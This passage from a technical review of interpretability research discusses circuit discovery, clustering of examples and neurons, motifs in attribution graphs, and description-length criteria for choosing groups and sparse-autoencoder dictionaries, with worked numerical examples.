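Marks and colleagues discuss two clusters and conclude from their circuits that each combines distinct mechanisms, contrary to first impressions. One cluster seemed to consist of number sequences that the model continued by counting up. Its circuit contained general entries for succession, but also narrow ones that responded to a pattern such as "A3 … A" and copied information from the 3. In the other cluster, the model predicted the word "to". One entry promoted "to" after words that can take an infinitive, and another promoted it after the objects of verbs or prepositions.

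This could happen because the clustering put together contexts that the model handles differently, or because the model uses both mechanisms at once in a single context. The average over the cluster looks much the same in either case. Two examples out of thousands also don't show how common such unions are. Marks and colleagues tested their method on hand-made sentences about subject–verb agreement and found that circuits of fewer than 100 parts accounted for most of the model's performance. But they judged the automatic clusters and circuits by inspection, and describe evaluating them as an open problem.

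### One circuit from two tasks

Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed tasks so that they would know what a circuit ought to separate. One task was addition, with prompts like "10 + 50 =". Another was *entity binding*, in which the model has to track which object is in which container. In one prompt, a medicine is in box D and a rose is in box C, and the prompt ends with "Box D contains the".

They scored each circuit by its *faithfulness*, the share of the model's performance that it recovers:

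f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

Here m is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a wrong one. G is the intact model. C is the model with everything outside the circuit replaced by its activations on an altered prompt, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the intact model, and 0 means it does no better than the fully altered one. Scores can fall below 0 or above 1.

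For each circuit, they used 600 prompts and kept the 5% of connections with the highest attributions, which they computed with integrated gradients. They tested the circuits on 200 new prompts per task. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
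| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit and the entity-binding circuit each failed completely or almost completely on the other task, which suggests that the model handles the two tasks differently. But the circuit from the mixed prompts matched the addition circuit on addition and did better than the entity-binding circuit on entity binding.

The mixed circuit's connections indicate that it mostly combines pieces of the two single-task circuits, rather than being one mechanism that serves both tasks. Of its connections, 28% also appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% in neither. All three circuits had the same number of connections, so the mixed circuit included only about 43% of the addition circuit, yet it still matched that circuit's score. It has room for pieces of both because a circuit of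 this size contains connections that it can do without.

A circuit can therefore reproduce a model's behaviour well and still combine several mechanisms. Someone who saw only the circuit and its two scores would have no reason to suspect that it combined more than one.

The effect appeared in all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tested with integrated gradients. Every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, while single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. The effect also appeared in GPT-2 when they removed connections one at a time instead of estimating their effects from gradients. A cruder estimate based on the gradient at a single point gave the same pattern for seven of nine pairs. One exception was addition with entity binding on Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity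 binding, so mixing doesn't always happen.

### When a circuit fails on another version of its task

Researchers rarely mix tasks as different as addition and questions about boxes, so the more relevant case is a single task that the model handles in several ways. To look for such cases, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the difficulty, wording or subject matter, for instance by replacing "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y". They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task.

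A circuit counted as failing to transfer to a new variant if it scored below that variant's own circuit by more than a margin for noise. This margin, estimated by resampling the test prompts, was typically about 0.06. The comparison covered 136 pairs of variants across three models.

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing with the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
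| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. All nine pairs for repeated sequences transferred in both directions, which shows that changing the prompt doesn't necessarily change the circuit.

The most common result was transfer in only one direction. In one set of prompts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a list named eight boxes and the question concerned one of them. One circuit was found on questions about the first box and another on questions about the last. On questions about the last box, the last-box circuit scored 0.93 and the first-box circuit scored 0.27. On questions about the first box, the last-box circuit scored 1.22 and the first-box circuit scored 0.80. Rai and colleagues allow that the mechanism for the last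 box may include everything needed for the first, or that the two mechanisms may be distinct and partly overlap.

A failure to transfer can also be very small. In five of the pairs, no circuit fell more than about 0.03 short of the target variant's own circuit, but two of these pairs still count as one-way because the shortfall in one direction was larger than the noise. In the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the shortfalls ranged from 0.06 to 0.54. At 0.06, a circuit from one variant recovered nearly as much of the model's performance on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did.

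The circuits in these seven pairs also shared many connections. Rai and colleagues measured overlap as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The overlap was between 0.30 and 0.48, compared with 0.03 for connections chosen at random. Circuits also depend on the sample of prompts, and two circuits found from separate halves of one variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58. The seven pairs are the best evidence that a model handles versions of a task differently, but partly overlapping mechanisms would produce the same results.

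### Grouping the examples before finding circuits

Rai and colleagues' remedy, Data-driven Circuit Discovery, divides the examples into groups before any averaging takes place and then finds a circuit for each group in the usual way. They don't prescribe how to form the groups. The version they tested uses clustering:

1. For each example, estimate the attribution of every connection. GPT-2 has 32,491 connections and Llama about a million.
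2. Mark the smallest set of connections that together account for 99% of the total attribution, and record each connection as 1 if it is in the set and 0 if it isn't. Two examples then count as similar if they rely on the same connections, even if the strengths differ.
3. Reduce each list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers with principal component analysis.
4. Sort the examples with k-means. To choose the number of clusters, compare how compact they are with clusters in random data.

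Rai and colleagues first applied this to mixtures of about 1,000 examples from different tasks. The algorithm had no task labels, but in all three models every cluster contained examples of a single task. GPT-2's examples formed seven clusters, four for completing names and three for completing sequences. The circuits from the sequence clusters scored highly on new sequence prompts and close to zero on almost all the name prompts, and the circuits from the name clusters showed the reverse. When they divided the same examples at random, the resulting circuits worked on both tasks, as expected from the mixing experiment.

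This confirms that attributions differ between tasks, but the tasks also differ greatly in wording, so clustering the prompts by their words alone might have separated them too. Rai and colleagues compared their clusters with random groups, not with clusters based on words or activations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the attributions added.

Variants of a single task are a harder test because the prompts are more alike. Here the criterion for choosing the number of clusters produced too many, with a median of ten where there were only two or three variants. Rai and colleagues therefore set the number of clusters to the number of variants. The results show how well the method works when the number of variants is already known, which it wouldn't be for a researcher with an unlabelled dataset.

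For the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, the clusters matched the variants well. All the name examples and 87–99% of the entity-binding examples fell into clusters dominated by one variant. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed the same pattern more weakly. Random groups showed such a split in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters' circuits were not consistently better separated than those from random groups.

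The clusters and the transfer tests also disagreed sometimes. In Llama, the clusters exactly separated sums written in symbols from sums written in words, although the circuit for each form worked almost as well on the other form as that form's own circuit did. The clusters may reflect how the model reads the two kinds of prompt, with most of the calculation shared. In entity binding, by contrast, the clusters did not separate prompts by punctuation. They contained equal numbers of prompts with commas and with full stops, even though the circuit for full stops did much worse on prompts with commas than the circuit for commas did.

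Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses that still need testing about where the model's processing differs. The method assumes that the attributions reflect the mechanism, and whether that holds depends on how they are computed. With integrated gradients, every circuit scored above 0.3 on the kind of prompt used to find it. With the gradient at a single point, 17 of 59 circuits scored below 0.3, so clusters of those attributions could easily mislead. A researcher also has to work out what the examples in each cluster have in common. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign a new example to a cluster.

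## Which parts of a model are repeatedly used together?

One can also sort the parts of the model instead of the inputs. Two neurons go in the same group if the model tends to rely on both for the same predictions. Shilov and colleagues did this with the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B and found thousands of small groups. Ablating the groups on new prompts confirmed that many of them matter, but they account for part of the prediction on only about one prompt in ten.

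*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons can be as good a choice of part as the entries of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), although many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In a test of subject-verb agreement, as in "The parents are", about 200 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, counted separately at each token position, preserved nearly all of the model's performance, and removing them destroyed nearly all of it. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they took the numbers in the MLP's output as the neurons. Using the MLP's intermediate units instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

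### Linking neurons that appear together

Shilov and colleagues score every neuron at the last token of each prompt by its attribution (activation times gradient). They keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, which gives 150 neurons per prompt. They leave out the last two layers because the attributions there are spread over more neurons.

The scores were checked against neurons in layer 18 that earlier work had linked to arithmetic. The 40 neurons with the highest average scores included 14 of the 15 known neurons for questions about weekdays, but only 17 of the 28 for plain addition.

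Next, they count how many prompts each pair of neurons shares. Neurons that appear on many prompts will often coincide by chance, so the links in the graph are z-scores, which measure how far a count lies above the chance level. The paper describes the z-score without giving a formula. A standard version is

E = n(A) × n(B) / N

z = [n(A and B) − E] / √E

N is the number of prompts, n(A) is the number on which neuron A appears, n(B) is the same count for neuron B, and E is the overlap expected by chance. The formula treats the overlap as a Poisson count, whose standard deviation is √E.

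Suppose neuron A appears on 10,000 of ten million prompts and neuron B on 20,000. Chance predicts 20 joint appearances. If there are 60, z is 40/√20, or about 8.9. (The exact variance for a random overlap would give almost the same result.) Shilov and colleagues keep a link if z is at least 8 and the neurons share at least five prompts, so this pair would stay linked. The overlap that a pair needs depends heavily on how common its neurons are:

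| Prompts with A | Prompts with B | Overlap expected by chance | Overlap needed for a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 20 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 102,530 |

In the last row, an overlap only 2.5% above chance is enough to produce a high z-score because there are so many prompts. A high z-score makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the association can still be weak. Two neurons can also be active together without contributing to the same operation, because the subjects they respond to often occur in the same texts.

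### Choosing how finely to divide the graph

To find groups in this graph, Shilov and colleagues use the Leiden algorithm with a score called the Constant Potts Model:

Q = Σ [ W − γ n(n − 1)/2 ]

The sum runs over the groups. W is the total weight of the links inside a group, n is its number of neurons, and n(n − 1)/2 is its number of pairs. The formula subtracts γ, the resolution, for every pair, linked or not. Grouping neurons therefore scores higher than leaving them separate only if their average z-score per pair is above γ.

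Suppose three neurons have pairwise z-scores of 300, 200 and 100. At γ = 128, keeping all three scores 600 − 384 = 216 and keeping only the strongest pair scores 300 − 128 = 172, so the algorithm selects the group of three. At γ = 256, the scores are −168 and 44, so it selects the pair.

No single resolution suits every mechanism, so the researchers ran the algorithm at resolutions of 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 and pooled the results. The best single resolution, 256, produced groups that passed the tests described below on 5.7% of new prompts. Pooling the groups from all six raised this to 10.3%, and adding eight more resolutions raised it only to 10.4%.

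They also removed 17 "always on" neurons, which appeared in the top five on more than 20% of prompts, and discarded groups of more than 128 neurons.

### Three tests for each group

Appearing together doesn't show that a group affects the output, so Shilov and colleagues tested the groups on another ten million prompts. They set neurons to zero at the last token and applied the same KL divergence thresholds as before: at least 0.7 for a disrupted prediction and at most 0.2 for a preserved one. In a chosen set of layers, a group has to pass three tests on the same prompt:

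1. *Community necessity*: setting the group's neurons to zero disrupts the prediction.
2. *Sufficiency*: setting all the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero, except the always-on ones, preserves it.
3. *Layer necessity*: setting the group to zero as well, so that only the always-on neurons remain, disrupts it.

Without the last test, any group would look sufficient in layers that the prediction doesn't need.

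The researchers test each group on many sets of layers, each a consecutive run from the list of layers where the group has neurons. A group with neurons in 15 layers has 120 such runs and can count as an explanation if it passes on any one of them. This makes it easier to pass by luck, so the pass rate needs to be compared with that of randomly assembled groups.

### The neurons behind "an"

After the article "an", one group promotes words that begin with a vowel sound. The full group passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". To see whether the group also works on "an" prompts in general, Shilov and colleagues drew 8,000 such prompts without checking whether the group had passed on them. They tested six of the group's neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14.

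Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons left most predictions almost unchanged. When the researchers removed more than 86,000 other neurons in these layers, keeping only the six and four always-on ones, the median was 0.053. The group was unnecessary for some prompts, such as those ending in a common expression like "to give you an", where the next word is "example".

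Removing all MLP neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones gave a median of 3.15, which is less damage than removing only the six neurons. The remaining neurons in those layers may push the output towards other words when the six are removed.

The group is also highly redundant. On 100 prompts where it passed the tests, the researchers tried all 64 subsets of the six neurons, each time keeping only one subset and removing all other MLP neurons in these layers, again except the always-on ones.

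| Neurons kept from the group | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 has the strongest effect on its own, but the others can replace it. Shilov and colleagues compare this to voting, in which several neurons contribute unequally to the same result. An experimenter who removed these neurons one at a time could easily conclude that none mattered. The rule of keeping five neurons per layer helps the search find such groups, because it ranks a neuron only against others in its layer and doesn't require a large score.

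By contrast, a group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text depends on one neuron in layer 23. The group spans layers 23 to 27 and helps the model write "Delta" after a passage about malware that disguises itself as "Delta.exe". Removing the layer 23 neuron raises the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, and the other six can't make up for the loss.

### How much of the model's behaviour the groups cover

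On 10.3% of new prompts, at least one group passes all three tests in at least one layer. The figure falls to 8.7% when a single group must account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. Groups of up to 16 neurons are enough for 6.7% of prompts. Each figure concerns only part of the prediction, because the rest of the model stays intact.

In a separate run on one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues compared the groups with a shuffled version. They swapped neurons between groups within each layer, which preserved each group's size and layers and each neuron's frequency. The real groups covered 9.9% of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.9%. Correct grouping therefore makes a large difference, but the shuffled groups still achieved more than a quarter of the real groups' coverage. One likely reason is that some groups owe their effect to a single important neuron, which has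 the same effect in a shuffled group.

The same run tested other ways of choosing the top five neurons. Groups based on activation alone covered only 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups. Groups based on gradients alone covered 6.3%. At least with this method, then, knowing which neurons are highly active together is a poor guide to which ones a prediction depends on.

To describe what each of 5,281 groups does, the researchers gave a language model up to 100 prompts per group, along with the predictions before and after the group was removed.

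| Class | Share of covered prompts | Share of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Token suppression | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Sub-word completion | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Most groups perform narrow operations, such as completing "each other" or suppressing one word. Grammar groups are rare but apply to many prompts. The more complex examples include an addition group of eight neurons and a multiplication group of 42. The model correctly completes "799 = 17 x" with 47, but prefers 43 without the multiplication group. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels written by a language model may be wrong or too broad. The table is therefore only a rough guide, though the coverage figures don't depend on the labels.

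Failing to find a group for a behaviour is weak evidence that no small set of neurons produces it. The search data may contain too few examples of the behaviour, or the attribution scores may miss the neurons. Groups for common behaviours are also easier to find, so it is hard to test the researchers' suggestion that training tends to produce small groups for frequent operations with precise answers.

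The method also looks only at the last token. For "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 at their own positions before others add them at the "=", and the method can find only the neurons active at the "=".

At each resolution, the algorithm also places every neuron in exactly one group, so a neuron that takes part in several mechanisms is grouped with only one of them. Pooling the resolutions allows some overlap, but only between groups from different resolutions.

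### Do related tasks share parts?

How serious that restriction is depends on how often mechanisms share neurons. To study this, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a small transformer with about 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols. They then looked for a separate circuit for each of ten operations, such as copying a string, reversing it, or swapping its first and last symbols. The search was supervised, since they chose the operations, but it allows a direct comparison of circuits for related tasks.

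To find a circuit, the method gave each activation in the attention and MLP outputs an adjustable switch between 0 and 1. Training adjusted the switches to keep as few activations as possible while still reproducing the full model's predictions. The method replaced the other activations with their averages. In small networks built from known programs, it recovered every neuron in the intended circuits. In the trained model, the circuits kept 13% to 39% of the activations.

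For each pair of circuits, Mondorf and colleagues measured what fraction of the smaller circuit also belonged to the larger one. If the circuits were random sets of activations, the expected fraction would equal the larger circuit's share of all activations.

| Circuits | Share of all activations | Share of the smaller circuit in common | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse and swap | 16% and 16% | 62% | 16% |
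| Copy and reverse | 13% and 16% | 57% | 16% |
| Copy and repeat | 13% and 20% | 42% | 20% |
| Append and prepend | 34% and 39% | 61% | 39% |

The overlaps are well above these chance levels, but those levels are probably too low because circuits aren't spread evenly over the network. For instance, the copy circuit includes many activations in the attention modules that carry information from the input to the output, and almost none in the other modules of the output half. Two circuits that rely on the same modules would overlap more than random selections, even if the neurons within each module were selected independently.

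Circuits that shared parts could not always do each other's tasks. The reverse and swap circuits overlapped heavily, but the swap circuit reversed only 27% of strings correctly and the reverse circuit swapped only 1%. The circuit for repeating a string contained less than half of the copy circuit but copied 90% of strings correctly, while the copy circuit never repeated a string correctly.

Each of the other circuits contains between 42% and 57% of the copy circuit. This only partly supports Mondorf and colleagues' claim that the copy circuit is largely embedded in the others, which would fit the idea that the model reuses copying as a step. The repeat circuit may copy strings with partly different neurons.

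They also merged pairs of circuits. In the echo task, the model copies a string and adds its last symbol once more. The repeat circuit solved 6% of these problems and the reverse circuit none, but the merged circuit solved 78%. The researchers take such gains as a sign of some modularity. However, merging also cut accuracy on reversing from 96% to 10%, whereas independent modules should have kept their abilities. Part of this drop may have occurred because the merged circuit replaced the removed activations with values from the repeat task.

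These results make it risky to assign each neuron to only one group, at least in this small network. They also show that counting shared neurons can't establish whether two tasks share an operation.

### Looking for repeated wiring patterns

Researchers can also look for recurring patterns of connection, regardless of which particular parts are connected. They start from *attribution graphs*, each of which maps how parts of a model influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. The parts are usually the entries of *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but are trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how to build such a graph. The researcher replaces the MLPs with transcoders, then uses one backward pass per entry to measure the direct influence of all earlier entries on it. Each influence is drawn as a weighted arrow.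 The researcher then removes the entries and arrows with little influence on the output.

Biologists have long searched networks for *motifs*, small patterns of connection that occur more often than one would expect. *Multilayer Network of Language* (2015), a study of networks of words and their parts, gives the usual score for three-node patterns:

Z = (N − mean of N in random networks) / standard deviation of N in random networks

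N is the number of times a pattern occurs. The random networks keep each node's number of connections but change which nodes are connected. Dividing each score by the square root of the sum of all the squared scores leaves only their relative sizes, so that networks of different sizes can be compared.

An informal analysis applied this method to 99 attribution graphs with 24 to 433 nodes, comparing each graph with 1,000 random versions. The *feedforward loop*, a pattern in which A influences C both directly and through B, was more common than expected in every graph, with an average Z-score of 25.7. Simple chains, in which A influences B and B influences C, were more common than expected in 97% of the graphs. No graph contained a cycle of three nodes.

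Arrows in these graphs always run from earlier to later stages of the computation, so the absence of cycles is not a discovery about the model. For the same reason, two nodes cannot influence each other. Only four of the 13 connected three-node patterns are possible: the chain, the feedforward loop, one node influencing two others, and two nodes influencing a third.

This rule also affects the scores for loops. Suppose a graph contains 1,000 triangles of connected nodes. If each arrow pointed in a random direction, about 250 would be cycles and 750 would be feedforward loops, with a standard deviation of about 14 if the triangles were independent. When every arrow has to run forward, all 1,000 are feedforward loops, and that constraint alone gives a Z of about 18.

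The random graphs in the analysis were supposed to keep all arrows pointing forward, which would have ruled out this explanation. But the analysis also reported average scores of −15 to −17 for patterns in which two nodes influence each other. If all arrows pointed forward, neither the real nor the random graphs would contain such patterns, and their scores would be undefined. Some of the random graphs must therefore have contained backward arrows, which may partly explain the high score for feedforward loops. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), an anonymous workshop draft without experiments, recommends random graphs that preserve the density, the connections per node and the order of the layers. Repeating the analysis with such graphs, after checking that they meet these conditions, would show how many loops the forward order explains.

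The most prominent pattern also depends partly on the choice of transcoder, which determines how the computation is divided into parts. The analysis compared two kinds of transcoder on 21 prompts for Claude Haiku, a model from Anthropic. With transcoders that each cover one layer, feedforward loops had the highest scores on every prompt. With transcoders that write to several later layers, chains scored slightly higher on 13 of the 21.

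Even a reliable motif would be weak evidence of a recurring computation, because two graphs can both contain many feedforward loops while using entirely different entries for different purposes. The scores also barely differed between kinds of task. The average profiles for arithmetic, code, factual recall and the other categories had cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.998.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) instead checks whether the same entries recur in graphs for different prompts. For a chosen concept, such as toxicity or sentiment, it traces what contributes to a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that detects the concept from the activations. The graphs shared a core of entries, while the entries outside it varied by prompt. The entries that best predicted the probe's output appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random entry, with the highest and most stable ratios for toxicity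 and sentiment. This is more direct evidence that a model reuses parts, but a random entry is a weak baseline because some entries are common in all kinds of text. Comparing each entry with equally common ones, as the z-score for pairs of neurons does, would show how much of the recurrence is specific to the concept.

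## How many patterns are there, and can compression decide?

In most of the methods described so far, the researcher chooses the number of groups. Rai and colleagues tried an automatic criterion, but it produced too many groups on variants of a single task. Clustering error can't be used to choose the number, because adding clusters keeps lowering it. A common proposal is to count the length of each additional group's description, and to add groups only while the total description gets shorter.

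### Counting the bits

Under the *minimum description length* (MDL) principle, the best model is the one that lets someone write down the data in the fewest bits, including the bits for the model itself. In a *two-part code*, the total is

L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to encode the model M, and L(D | M) is the number needed to encode the data D once the model is known. An ideal code uses −log₂ P bits for an outcome with probability P, so one label out of eight equally likely ones takes 3 bits. A model that captures a regularity makes the data more probable, so the data takes fewer bits to encode.

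Suppose the data are 1,000 points in a plane and each coordinate is a 16-bit number. Written out directly, they take 32,000 bits. With a clustering, we instead list the cluster centres and give each point a label and a *residual*, its offset from the centre. Going from 4 to 8 clusters adds four centres with two numbers each (128 bits) and lengthens every label from 2 bits to 3 (1,000 bits). Eight clusters therefore give a shorter description only if encoding the residuals takes at least 1,129 fewer bits.

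Whether they do depends on the data. Suppose the points form eight round groups of equal size, each with a standard deviation of 100 steps in both directions. The groups lie in four widely separated pairs, and the two centres in a pair are 1,000 steps apart horizontally. Coding a residual with a bell curve of standard deviation σ takes about log₂ σ + 2.05 bits per coordinate. With four clusters, each covers a whole pair, so its horizontal standard deviation is 510 steps. With 16 clusters, each group is split in half, and the standard deviation across the split falls from 100 steps to 60.

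| Clusters | Centres | Labels | Residuals | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 | 2,000 | 19,732 | 21,860 |
| 8 | 256 | 3,000 | 17,382 | 20,638 |
| 16 | 512 | 4,000 | 16,652 | 21,164 |

The description is shortest with eight clusters, which is the number of groups in the data. Sixteen clusters have smaller residuals, which take 730 fewer bits to describe, but the additional centres and longer labels take 1,256 more.

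The principle also avoids splitting the data when there are no groups. If the points are spread evenly over an area, doubling the number of clusters halves the area that each one covers. This saves about one bit per point in the residuals but adds one bit per point to the labels. These changes roughly cancel, so the description gets longer because it must include the extra centres.

Sixteen bits for each coordinate of a centre is more than necessary. A mean estimated from n points is uncertain by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so there is no benefit in stating it more finely, and the useful precision grows as ½ log₂ n bits. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, choose this precision for the numbers in an image dictionary. The same term appears in the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which researchers often use to choose the number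 of clusters, or of hidden states in a sequence:

BIC = −2 ln P(D | M) + p ln n

P(D | M) is the highest probability that the model can give the data, p is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and a lower BIC is better. Dividing by 2 ln 2 converts the formula into bits:

−log₂ P(D | M) + (p/2) log₂ n

With 1,000 points, each adjustable number takes about 5 bits, so the four extra centres take 40 bits instead of 128. Ramírez and Sapiro note that the two-part code and BIC are equivalent only in the limit of large amounts of data. They also point out that MDL uses a probability model to describe data, not to claim how the data arose. This is a serious limitation when looking for the parts of a network, since that is a question about how the data arose.

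### Rules between neurons in different layers

In *What's in the Box?*, an early application to neural networks, Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021) used ExplaiNN on image classifiers. They recorded only whether each neuron was active on each image, and searched for rules of the form X → Y, where X and Y are sets of neurons in different layers. Such a rule means that when the neurons in X are active, those in Y usually are too.

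A rule is worth including if it shortens the record. The supplement, *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules*, gives an example with 100 rows and four items. The rows can stand for images and the items for neurons. Neuron A is active on 40 images, B on 35, C on 33 and D on 35. Without rules, the record has to specify separately for each neuron which images activate it. For A, this takes 93 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 40 images from 100.

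Of the 40 images that activate A, 30 also activate B and C. With the rule A → B, C, we can pick out those 30 from A's 40 images using only 30 bits, then list the five other images that activate B and the three others that activate C.

| What one has to write down | Bits without the rule | Bits with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Images that activate A | 93 | 93 |
| Images that activate B and C | 178 | 73 |
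| Images that activate D | 90 | 90 |
| The model (counts and any rule) | 15 | 28 |
| Total | 376 | 284 |

ExplaiNN starts without such rules and keeps adding or merging them while the total description length falls, so the researcher doesn't have to choose how many to use. Real activations are noisy, so the method allows a rule to apply when only some of the neurons in X are active, and to hold when only some of those in Y are. It then lists the exceptions separately. There are far too many possible rule sets to check them all, so the search is greedy and can miss the shortest description.

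In a network trained on handwritten digits, one filter detected horizontal edges, and the rules showed that 0, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 share the part of it that responds to their top stroke. In a network trained on photographs, the rules associated several groups of neurons with the label "Great Dane". A single picture generated for the whole class was unreadable, but pictures generated to activate each group showed different coat colours and markings, so the rules had separated patterns that a search by class would have blended.

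However, a rule records which neurons are active together, and its arrow shows only the order in which they are described. Fischer and colleagues work backwards from the output layer, so X can be a class label and Y the neurons in the layer before it, even though the network computes Y first. The rule is equally useful for compression either way, because the saving depends only on how often X and Y occur together.

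### Choosing a dictionary by its bits

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raise the same problem of number twice, since one has to choose both the size of the dictionary and how many entries may be active at once. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to choose them by description length. To pass on an activation vector, one names the active dictionary entries and gives the strength of each. If K entries out of D are active and each strength takes B bits, the cost is at most about

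K × (B + log₂ D)

They apply this to an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 with 25,000 entries, of which 65 are active on a typical token. Identifying each active entry takes log₂ 25,000 ≈ 14.61 bits and recording its strength takes another 7, for a total of 65 × 21.61 ≈ 1,405 bits per token. Recording all 768 numbers in the activation vector at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits.

The formula leaves out the dictionary, which contains 19.2 million numbers. At 7 bits each, storing them would take as many bits as the method saves over about 34,000 tokens, so the omission matters little for a large body of text. But it is decisive in the extreme case where the dictionary has a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Each token then needs only one entry, which takes about 2,006 bits by the formula. (The paper gives 13,993, which does not follow from its formula.) That is well below 5,376, but the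 dictionary would be impossible to write down.

A bigger problem is that the SAE's 1,405 bits give only an approximate copy of the activations, which accounts for 93% of their variance. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison slightly unfair. *Rate–distortion theory*, which studies how few bits (the rate) suffice for a given amount of error (the distortion), suggests that it is very unfair. If an error of 7% of the variance is acceptable, an ideal code needs at most ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.92 bits, per number on average. For 768 numbers that is 1,473 bits, without any dictionary of features. The SAE's figure is also an upper bound, since a better code would use fewer bits for common entries. Even so, most of the gap between 1,405 and 5,376 bits could come from accepting an error rather than from finding structure.

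Their other experiment avoids this problem by comparing SAEs of different sizes that have the same error, all trained on images of handwritten digits. Very large dictionaries with few active entries learned something close to whole digits from the dataset, while small dictionaries with many active entries learned tiny fragments. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its entries looked like pen strokes that could be reused in several digits. This is the most encouraging result for the approach, because people would also describe digits by their strokes. It shows that compression can find reusable parts in images, but the SAEs weren't trained on a network's activations, so it doesn't show that compression can find the parts of a network.

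Ayonrinde and colleagues also use description length to decide whether a combination of properties should have its own dictionary entry. Suppose properties A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. One dictionary has entries for A and B, and uses both when the properties occur together. Another has separate entries for "A only", "B only" and "A and B". The second uses one entry where the first uses two, so training for sparsity alone favours it. If each entry is coded separately, the description lengths are as follows.

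| How often A and B occur together | Bits per token with two entries | Bits per token with three entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (as expected by chance) | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% of tokens | 0.938 | 0.859 |

The preferred dictionary depends on how often the combination occurs in the text, so it can change even if the network stays the same. It also depends on coding the entries separately. A code that accounted for which entries occur together would need the same number of bits with either dictionary, about 0.85 in the second row, because each dictionary's entries can be worked out from the other's. The researchers chose separate coding because people need to understand each entry on its own. This is a good reason to prefer one description to another, but it is based on the reader's needs rather than on anything in the network.

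### Splitting the weights and merging the pieces

Both of these approaches compress activations. Bushnaq and colleagues instead look for a short account of the weights that a model needs on each input. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits each weight table W into a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

Each piece measures how far the incoming vector points in direction V and adds that much of direction U to the output. There can be more pieces than the table has rows or columns, so the pieces don't have to correspond to single neurons or attention heads.

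During training, a second network predicts how much each piece matters at each token position, on a scale from 0 to 1. One part of the training goal keeps these values as low as possible. Another requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the unimportant pieces are removed, wholly or partly and in any combination. Testing every combination is impossible, so the method tries random ones and searches for those that change the output most. A further penalty favors splitting pieces that matter on many inputs.

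Earlier versions of the method worked mainly on toy networks. Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They provided 38,912 pieces, and the method used 9,972 of them. It counted an average of 205 as important at a given position, which makes the description sparse. Removing random amounts of the others raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, so some of what the description leaves out does matter. The original model had reached a loss of 2.84 after about 27% of its training.

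A mechanism can involve several weight tables, so pieces from different tables may belong together. The researchers group them by description length. If k is the number of groups, sᵢ the number of positions where at least one piece in group i matters, and rᵢ the number of pieces in it, the cost is

Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

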